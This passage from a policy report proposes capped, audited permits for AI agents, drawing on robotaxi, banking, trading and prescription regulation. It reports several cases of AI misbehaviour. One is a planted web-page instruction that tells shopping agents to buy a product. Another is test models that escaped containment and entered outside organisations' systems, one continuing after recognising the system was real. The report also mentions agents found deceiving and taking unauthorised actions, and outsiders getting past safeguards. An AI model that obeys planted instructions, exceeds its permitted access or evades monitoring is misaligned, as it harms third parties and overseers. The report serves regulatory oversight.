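If each of the 5,000 sessions made a $200 purchase at the same moment, together they would spend $1 million. The daily total is the binding cap because it stops them at $250,000, after 1,250 purchases. It would also bind on a busy but normal day, since at an average of $40 a purchase the company would have to stop after 6,250 purchases.

The session cap is loose by comparison. If each session lasts 15 minutes and one in three ends in a purchase, 6,250 purchases need 18,750 sessions, or about 195 at a time on average. Even an evening peak five times as high would be only about 1,000. The regulator could lower the session cap to 1,000 with little effect on the company. This would help limit harm that a spending limit does not, such as a fault that makes every active session reveal its customer's address.

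The total should cover any 24-hour period, not a calendar day. Otherwise an agent that malfunctioned at 11:50 p.m. could spend $250,000 before midnight and another $250,000 just after.

#### Evidence for a step-up

An independent auditor would pick purchases at random and compare each with the customer's instructions. A serious error might be buying something the customer had ruled out, paying a fraudulent seller or disclosing card details, while a minor mistake, such as buying a towel in the wrong shade, would not count.

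If an audit of 3,000 purchases finds no serious errors, the serious-error rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. For 30,000 purchases, the limit is about 0.01%. The permit could raise the agent's capacity cap at each of these two points.

| Clean audited purchases | Serious errors below | New 24-hour total | Errors a day still possible at the new total |
|---|---|---|---|
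| 3,000 | 0.1% | $500,000 | About 12 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | $2.5 million | About 6 |

The last column assumes an average purchase of $40 and gives the worst result consistent with the record, so a typical agent that passes should do better. Ten times as much evidence supports five times as much spending while halving the number of errors the public might face.

The company could make 3,000 purchases in half a day, but auditing them at five minutes each would take 250 hours, and auditing 30,000 would take 2,500 hours. If the auditor checks 100 purchases a day up to the first step-up and 250 a day after it, the second step-up comes after about 138 days. The longer period is useful because it gives faults tied to dates or outages time to appear.

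A good agent should not have to restart its audit because of one unlucky error. The company could continue the audit instead, since about 47,000 audited purchases with at most one serious error give the same confidence as 30,000 with none.

A change of model should restart the count. Shajari's distinction is useful here because the old audits would be genuine but would describe a different agent. They would also be weaker evidence if the regulator raised the purchase limit to $1,000, because the agent would start buying laptops and flights, and those purchases go wrong in different ways from kettle purchases.

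At $2.5 million a day, the session cap would now limit a sudden loss, because a fault that hit every session at once could cost at most $1 million if each made one purchase. On the earlier assumptions, evening peaks would also need nearly 10,000 sessions. The regulator would therefore have to decide separately whether to raise the session cap, and it would learn very little about the danger of a simultaneous fault from audits of individual purchases.

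#### The incident that triggers a cut

Five confirmed serious errors in 24 hours would automatically reduce the permit's total to $25,000 and require the customer to confirm every purchase. These restrictions would last until the company had explained the errors and the repaired agent had passed 3,000 audits.

At the original cap, a threshold of five serious errors a day separates good agents from bad ones fairly well. If errors are independent and customers report all of them, an agent that errs once in 10,000 purchases would reach five in a day about once in six years, while one that errs once in 1,000 would do so on about three days in four. This matters because the worse agent has about a 5% chance of passing the first audit. The threshold has to rise with the cap, because at $2.5 million a day even the better agent would make about six serious errors daily, and a threshold of five could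 no longer distinguish its normal operation from a fault.

A single confirmed case of an agent following planted instructions should also trigger the cut. For example, a dishonest seller might hide text on a web page that tells visiting agents to buy its product. If this works once, the seller can repeat it and others can copy it. Random audits are a poor test for this because they mostly sample honest shops, so the regulator should also pay outsiders to attack the agent before each step-up.

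#### Who enforces each cap

The payment firm is the most useful gatekeeper, a role brokers play in share trading. It sees the price of each purchase, can refuse it, and often handles the dispute when a customer complains. It would need to tell the agent's purchases from the customer's own, perhaps by giving each agent a separate card number. It should also count a purchase as soon as the agent requests it, which Knight Capital failed to do with its orders.

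The payment firm should check the permit and the customer's own limit immediately before the agent's software releases a payment towards the bank. In Shajari's list of stages, the software creates the payment and releases it, the bank accepts it, and the ledger records it. Once the bank has accepted the payment, it is too late to cut the agent's authority, and the customer needs a refund. Shajari cites a warning from OWASP, a software security group, about a purchasing agent that gets approval, keeps working after its user has lowered the spending limit, and pays under the old approval.

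The model provider can count sessions because each one sends it requests, and it could refuse to open the 5,001st. A payment firm can't count sessions that have not yet bought anything. If the company uses models from several providers, each would see only part of the traffic, and the cloud host that runs the agent's software would be better able to count sessions. The permit should name one of these firms to enforce the cap, or divide the 5,000 sessions between them in fixed shares. If the company uses two payment firms, the permit should do the same for the spending total, since each firm could otherwise allow $250,000.

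The model provider and the cloud host have little reason to be strict, because both earn more when the agent runs more. The regulator could require them to keep records and fine them for exceeding the cap. The conflict of interest is greatest when one company builds the model, rents out the computing and sells the shopping agent. Then the payment firm may be the only gatekeeper the permit holder does not own, and the regulator should rely mainly on the spending caps.

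## What the cases share, where they differ, and whether the model fits AI agents

The sample permit for a shopping agent takes its payment checks from share trading and its reviewed cases from Utah's prescription pilot. The table compares share trading and the Utah pilot with the other six cases.

| Case | What the limit counts | Who set it | Evidence for a step-up | Speed of a cut | Appeal | Outcome |
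|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, 2022–2023 | Cars, up to 30 at night | Cruise proposed it and the CPUC accepted | Complete application and safety plan | 22 days after the crash | Hearing on request, but no pause | Suspended, then closed |
| Waymo, 2026 | No number, only roads, areas and hours | DMV, on Waymo's application | Extra test miles and a safety case | 6 days after the first November incident | Hearing within 21 days of a request | Off California's freeways, still on its streets |
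| Exempt vehicles | 2,500 vehicles added a year | Congress | None, since only a new law can raise it | NHTSA can change other conditions by letter | Federal courts | Zoox approved with 105 vehicles |
| Delivery drones | 100 active aircraft | FAA, in a proposal | A certificate with stricter duties | Not in force | Not in force | Final rule due in December 2026 |
| New banks | Deposits | Bank regulators | Listed conditions in Britain, the regulator's judgement in Singapore | Deadline of one or two years in Britain and Australia | Tribunal in Britain | Some won full licences, but Xinja and Volt later closed |
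| Trading algorithms | Value, price and number of orders | Each firm, under regulators' rules | None required in advance | Under a second | Staff can override some blocks | Citigroup's controls blocked about 57% of a mistaken order before trading |
| Utah prescriptions | 250 reviewed prescriptions per drug group | The state, from the company's proposal | Reviewed cases and agreement with doctors | Any time the state chooses | None in the agreement | Still in phase one in August 2026 |
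| Frontier models | Organisations with access | Anthropic, then federal officials | Unpublished | About seven hours in June 2026 | Licence application or lawsuit | Government limits ended within three weeks |

The table leaves out Wells Fargo, whose cap penalised an established bank for misconduct.

### Patterns across the cases

Regulators rarely said in advance what evidence they would need to raise a cap. Bank regulators and Utah came closest, but a British bank could meet all its conditions without showing that it lends well, and a Utah doctor could agree with a renewal that a recent blood test would have ruled out. California sets a number of test miles but no pass mark. In August 2026, the CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* allowed Waymo to carry passengers in a larger area and in a new type of vehicle. The approval relied on an updated safety plan, which describes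 a company's procedures, not its results.

Regulators have a partial excuse, because nobody can list every important failure of a technology that has barely started operating. Nobody in San Francisco predicted that a robotaxi would drag a pedestrian. But the city had asked for readiness measures before the August 2023 vote, and even a crude measure would have given the CPUC something to check.

The companies often supplied the numbers. Cruise proposed 30 cars, Doctronic proposed its own review thresholds, and trading firms set their own order limits. Companies tend to choose numbers that fit their business plans, so a number doesn't restrain a company until it wants to grow. Congress's limit of 2,500 vehicles avoids this problem but doesn't account for how safe a particular vehicle is.

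Cuts usually followed a problem that outsiders had seen. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet after a collision with a fire engine, and the DMV learned from another government agency that the Cruise car had moved with the pedestrian underneath. Before the DMV restricted Waymo, a video of a Waymo car trying to pass a police traffic break had gone viral, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models after researchers at Amazon got past the models' safeguards.

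There are exceptions. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes a 2021 crash in which a test car from the robotaxi developer Pony.ai hit a road divider and a traffic sign. The DMV withdrew the company's permit soon after receiving a report of the crash. The eight cases are also a biased sample, because a cut that followed an unpublicized report to a regulator would attract little attention.

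Even so, the pattern is a bad sign for AI agents. When a robotaxi blocks a fire engine, bystanders see it and some can record or report it, but no one sees an agent overpay a supplier, and the agent's owner may notice weeks later or never.

The fastest cuts came with the weakest rights of appeal. That matters little if the cut is small. A broker's system rejects an order without a hearing, but a mistake blocks only one trade. The Commerce Department's letter, by contrast, removed two models from all their users, and Anthropic had no quick way to contest it. California's freeway order took longer but left most of Waymo's service running.

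### Five conditions for a cap

A cap can limit harm and produce useful evidence only under certain conditions:

- **Something countable.** The regulator needs a unit, such as cars, deposits or payments, that the permit holder cannot easily redefine.
- **Harm that grows with exposure.** Halving the cap should roughly halve the expected harm. This is true of wrong purchases, but not of Anthropic's Mythos model, where the main danger was a single hostile user.
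- **Incidents the regulator can see.** Otherwise a clean record may only mean that nobody looked.
- **An operator it can identify.** Someone has to receive the order to stop and pay for the damage.
- **A stop that works.** Knight Capital's engineers had no guidance on when to disconnect their faulty system.

In *Resourced Authority*, Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026) propose a scheme with similar requirements that controls agents through their computing supply. The people whom an agent affects would decide how much computing it may use. Supporters contribute to one fund and objectors to another. The scheme adds the square roots of the contributions on each side and squares the result, so that many small contributors can outweigh a rich one. Five supporters who give 4 units each count for 100, while one objector who gives 36 units counts for 36, despite giving more than the five combined. If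 support exceeds opposition by a set margin, the agent receives a computing allowance that rises with the margin. External safety tests set a ceiling that no amount of support can raise.

Chandra and colleagues limit the scheme to agents with a known group of affected people, reversible harm that grows with computing power, and outcomes that somebody can verify. They exclude catastrophic harm. They also acknowledge that the agent might manipulate the people who vote on it, a problem they leave unsolved. A regulator that relies on customer satisfaction would have the same problem with a persuasive agent.

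Two details of the scheme would suit a capped permit. An agent needs a wider margin of support to start than to continue, so small changes of opinion don't keep switching it on and off. A permit could similarly require more evidence to restore a cap than to keep one. Each allowance also expires after a fixed period, so the agent stops unless somebody renews it, which is safer than relying on the regulator to find the agent before stopping it.

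### Three ways to deploy an agent

The conditions lead to different conclusions about whether the permit model fits an agent that a company runs in a regulated trade, a general agent that anyone can buy, or an agent that someone runs from a downloaded model.

| Condition | Hosted agent in a regulated trade | General agent sold to the public | Agent run from downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something countable | Yes, such as claims or prescriptions | Partly, because actions vary so much | Only actions that pass through another firm |
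| Harm grows with exposure | Mostly | For errors, much less for misuse | For errors, much less for misuse |
| Visible incidents | Yes, with audits | Partly | Rarely |
| Identifiable operator | Yes | The provider, but not always the user | Only if a known firm runs it |
| Working stop | Yes | Yes, but it may cut off everyone | Only if a known firm runs it |

Suppose an insurer uses an agent to settle claims for damaged phones. The insurer already has a licence, knows its customers and records each payment. The regulator can cap the number and value of claims that the agent settles alone. Customers will complain about wrongly refused claims but not about overpayments, so auditors must check a random sample of payments as well as the complaints. If the regulator stops the agent, employees have to take over, so the insurer must keep enough trained staff. The permit should therefore include a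 fallback plan, much as a new bank needs an exit plan.

A general agent might answer email, book flights and edit a company's database within the same hour. A limit of 1,000 actions a day would count a calendar entry the same as a bank transfer. The provider could instead cap the actions that can cause serious loss, such as payments, messages to many recipients and changes to other people's systems. The provider already handles every request, so it can count these actions, though it cannot always tell what they are for. A stranger who receives a fraudulent message may not know that an agent sent it, so the regulator will miss some of the harm.

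Stopping a general agent for only some of its users is also hard, as Anthropic found in June 2026. The provider should therefore have to demonstrate that it can stop an agent selectively before it receives a permit.

An agent run from a downloaded model satisfies the conditions only if its operator is known. If the insurer in the example ran its claims agent on its own computers with a downloaded model, it would still have a licence, customers and payment records, so a capped permit would work almost as well as with a rented model. If an anonymous person runs the same model at home, the regulator has no one to send an order to.

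### Agents that left their test environments

The hardest condition to meet may be that regulators can see incidents, and evidence from AI companies supports that view. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test of hacking ability and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched its own records of similar tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, involving six runs out of 141,006, in which its models had reached the internet and entered the systems of outside organisations. The earliest dated from April. Two of the three organisations replied to Anthropic, and neither had noticed the incident.

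Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding with the firm that ran the tests. The models mostly assumed the real systems were part of the exercise. An older model continued after recognising that a system was real, while the newest one stopped.

The tests ran without the safeguards that protect Anthropic's public products, and the company believes those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. The incidents are therefore weak evidence about how often a released agent would do the same. They are much stronger evidence of gaps in monitoring, because a leading developer and at least two of the organisations its models entered missed the problem for months. In August, Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that a British safety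 evaluation had also found agents built on both companies' models taking unauthorised actions online.

Random audits would probably have missed the Anthropic incidents, which involved six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. An auditor who read a random 1% of the runs would have had a 6% chance of picking any of the six. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have had to read about 39% of the runs, about 55,000. Anthropic found all three incidents by the day after it started its search because it knew what to look for. A regulator needs random audits to estimate how often ordinary errors happen and targeted searches to find rare events that it can describe in advance.

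Long delays in detection also weaken a cap. The earliest Anthropic incident went unnoticed for at least 85 days. An agent that fails ten times per million tasks and is capped at 10,000 tasks a day would average 8.5 failures in 85 days, compared with 0.7 in a week.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's search, which is a good argument for compulsory reporting. Every other company can learn from one company's report what to look for, and the report also helps a regulator that cannot inspect them all. The reports have to describe the fault, since Anthropic would not have known where to search from a count of incidents alone.

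California's rules for driverless cars offer a useful model. Under the DMV's 2026 regulations, each car must record its sensor data for at least the 30 seconds before a collision in a form that nobody can edit, and the company must keep the recording for three years. A company that had no collisions in a reporting period must state this, so the DMV can distinguish a clean record from a missing report. The DMV can also demand information after a credible account from another agency, a member of the public or a public website, and ask which software version was running.

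An agent's permit could likewise require the operator to keep a protected log of what the agent read and did, file reports even when nothing had gone wrong, and name the model version involved in each incident. The log would be cheaper to keep than video from a car but harder to interpret, because the record of a mistaken payment can look exactly like the record of a correct one until somebody checks what the customer wanted.

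The incidents also show that an instruction to an agent is a poor operating limit. Anthropic's models received a false description of their surroundings and acted on it. A permit that confines an agent to certain systems should require a barrier outside the model, and the operator should test that barrier before the agent starts work. Shajari similarly argues that writing an authorisation rule into a policy does not guarantee protection if nobody can reliably observe or enforce it.

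### Obstacles that software adds

#### One operator under several names

A company that has reached its cap could set up a second company and apply for another permit. Under the terms of the sample shopping permit, twenty companies with the same owner could together spend $5 million a day, instead of the $250,000 allowed for one. Robotaxi companies would struggle to do this because each car is a large object with a registration plate, while copying an agent takes seconds. Hadfield notes that China registers algorithms and chatbots but the United States has no register specifically for AI, so an American regulator could not look up how many agents one owner runs.

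The regulator can make it expensive to get around a cap by setting up many companies. Twenty permits would need twenty refund bonds, which would also cost $5 million, and each new company would have to start its audits from zero. Gatekeepers can count by owner instead of by company. Banks already have to find out who controls a business account. Hadfield would penalise business customers that fail to check an AI system's registration, as the law penalises employers that fail to check whether a worker may legally work.

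The record should also carry over between permits that cover the same software. The car that dragged the pedestrian was running under Cruise's deployment permit, but the California DMV (2023) suspended the company's driverless testing permit too, because test cars might behave in the same way. Similarly, if two companies' agents use the same model and surrounding software, both companies should face the consequences when either agent fails seriously.

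These measures do not prevent people from using someone else's access. VPN Central's *Unauthorized users reportedly accessed Anthropic’s restricted Mythos cyber model through vendor environment* relays a Bloomberg report that outsiders reached Mythos Preview through a supplier's systems, starting on the day Anthropic announced the model. Anthropic confirmed it was investigating. If the report is right, the effectiveness of a limit on approved organisations depended on their suppliers' security.

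#### One action that does all the harm

Suppose one task in a million causes a loss of $1 billion. A cap of 1,000 tasks a day limits the average loss to $1 million a day. But the loss comes all at once, and the chance that it happens within a year is still about 31%. A lower cap would reduce that chance but not the size of the loss.

Software can also spread the effects of a single act. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a model published a harmful file on a public site. The file was available for about an hour, and 15 outside systems ran it. A limit of one publication a day would have permitted the model to publish it.

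For many tasks, the regulator can cap the consequences as well as the number of actions. A permit can limit the size of a payment, the recipients of a message, or the records an agent may change before a person approves. It can also require a delay, such as 24 hours for every transfer above $10,000, so that the customer has time to cancel a mistake. Deleting records does less harm if the operator must keep a backup that the agent cannot reach.

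Delays and backups don't help against irreversible harm, such as detailed help with building a biological weapon. Even one success would be too many, so no starting cap makes sense. Chandra and colleagues exclude this kind of harm from their scheme for the same reason. A regulator should instead ban the activity or require a qualified person to approve each case.

#### Updates that void the evidence

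Under the sample permit, reaching the second step-up takes about 138 days of audits. A company that replaces its model every three months would never reach it if each replacement restarted the count. Competitive pressure makes frequent replacement likely, and some updates fix security faults that a company shouldn't leave in place to preserve its audit count.

Besides a new model, Shajari lists new instructions, tools, stored memories and learned skills as changes that matter, and describes experimental agents that rewrite their own instructions and memory while they work. Such an agent could drift from the version that passed the audit without anyone releasing an update. Under Shajari's rule, permissions should not carry over merely because the agent has the same name.

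A replay test would reduce the work needed to follow this rule. The company would save the shop pages and customer instructions from its 30,000 audited purchases, then give them to the new model without letting it pay. Auditors would need to examine only the purchases on which the old and new models differed. If the models differed on 2%, auditing those 600 purchases at five minutes each would take 50 hours, compared with 2,500 hours for a full audit. The regulator could then restore most of the old cap while the new model built up a smaller live record.

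Replays cannot show how the new model would react to shops that have changed their pages, or to attackers who have studied it. The permit should therefore require a new attack test for each new model. It should also keep an agent that rewrites its own instructions at the lowest cap, unless the company freezes those instructions between reviews.

#### Open-weight models

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which are the numbers that determine its behaviour. The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so a permit that limits a dangerous ability to approved companies delays its spread by months. Hadfield wrote that open-weight models were too small to fall under the proposed register of frontier models. That is no longer a good reason to leave them out, because the gap in ability is so small.

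A few months can still be valuable if defenders use them, as Anthropic's first partners did during the Mythos preview. Open weights can also help defenders. During the July breach, Hugging Face used a Chinese model running on its own computers, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026). A general ban on open-weight models could take a tool away from the victims of an attack.

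For commercial uses, the best approach is to license the activity, whichever model the company runs. Hadfield leaves open whether a business that downloads a model for internal use should have to check the model's registration. Basing the permit requirement on what the agent does could settle this. An agent that pays insurance claims would need a permit, while one that summarises a firm's own meetings would not.

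Anonymous operators would still need services such as payment, computing, phone numbers and email, but refusing these to unregistered agents would not stop a determined operator. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a model could not get the money for an account, so it found a free service instead. Free services rarely check their users closely, and requiring them to would burden millions of ordinary people.

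#### Agents run from abroad

A regulator cannot easily inspect a server in another country or collect a fine from a company with no local assets. Hadfield would require business customers to check a model's registration, which would help because a foreign developer would have to register to sell to them. Payment firms could apply the same check to foreign shopping agents, since the money comes from local accounts.

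Companies sometimes apply a restriction more widely than the law requires. California's freeway order covered two of Waymo's five freeway areas, but the company paused all five, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). A company that uses the same software everywhere has good reason to do this, because the same fault could cause an accident outside California, in Phoenix for example.

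These measures do not reach foreign criminals, who do not want a permit and may not need local customers. Cooperation between police forces and better security at the organisations under attack would do more to stop them than any licence.

### Where a capped permit fits

These obstacles are much smaller for some uses than for others. The table matches several uses with the controls that suit them best.

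| Use | Main control |
|---|---|
| Renewing prescriptions, settling small claims, buying household goods | Capped permit with audits and an outside gatekeeper |
| General assistant for the public | Caps on payments, mass messages and changes to other people's systems, with liability for the rest |
| Model with strong hacking ability | Vetted users, tested safeguards and security checks on suppliers |
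| Tests inside an AI company | Company-wide rules on containment, monitoring and incident reports |
| Anonymous agent on downloaded weights | Police work, checks by payment firms and cloud hosts, and stronger computer security |
| Irreversible harm on a large scale | A ban, or human approval of every action |

The internal tests involve no public service, so they need company-wide rules of the kind that Ball and Ramakrishnan propose. A permit for a shopping agent would have been irrelevant to the July disclosures, even if the same model later powered the agent.

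Agents that write software are a harder case. A regulator can count the changes an agent makes, but a change to a hospital's drug records carries a very different risk from a change to a restaurant's menu page, and a fault may stay hidden for a year. A short trial with a cap on the number of changes would therefore reveal little. Limiting which systems the agent may alter without a person's review would make more sense, and the hospital's regulator could widen that list slowly. The restaurant needs no permit, since it can restore the previous version of its menu page.
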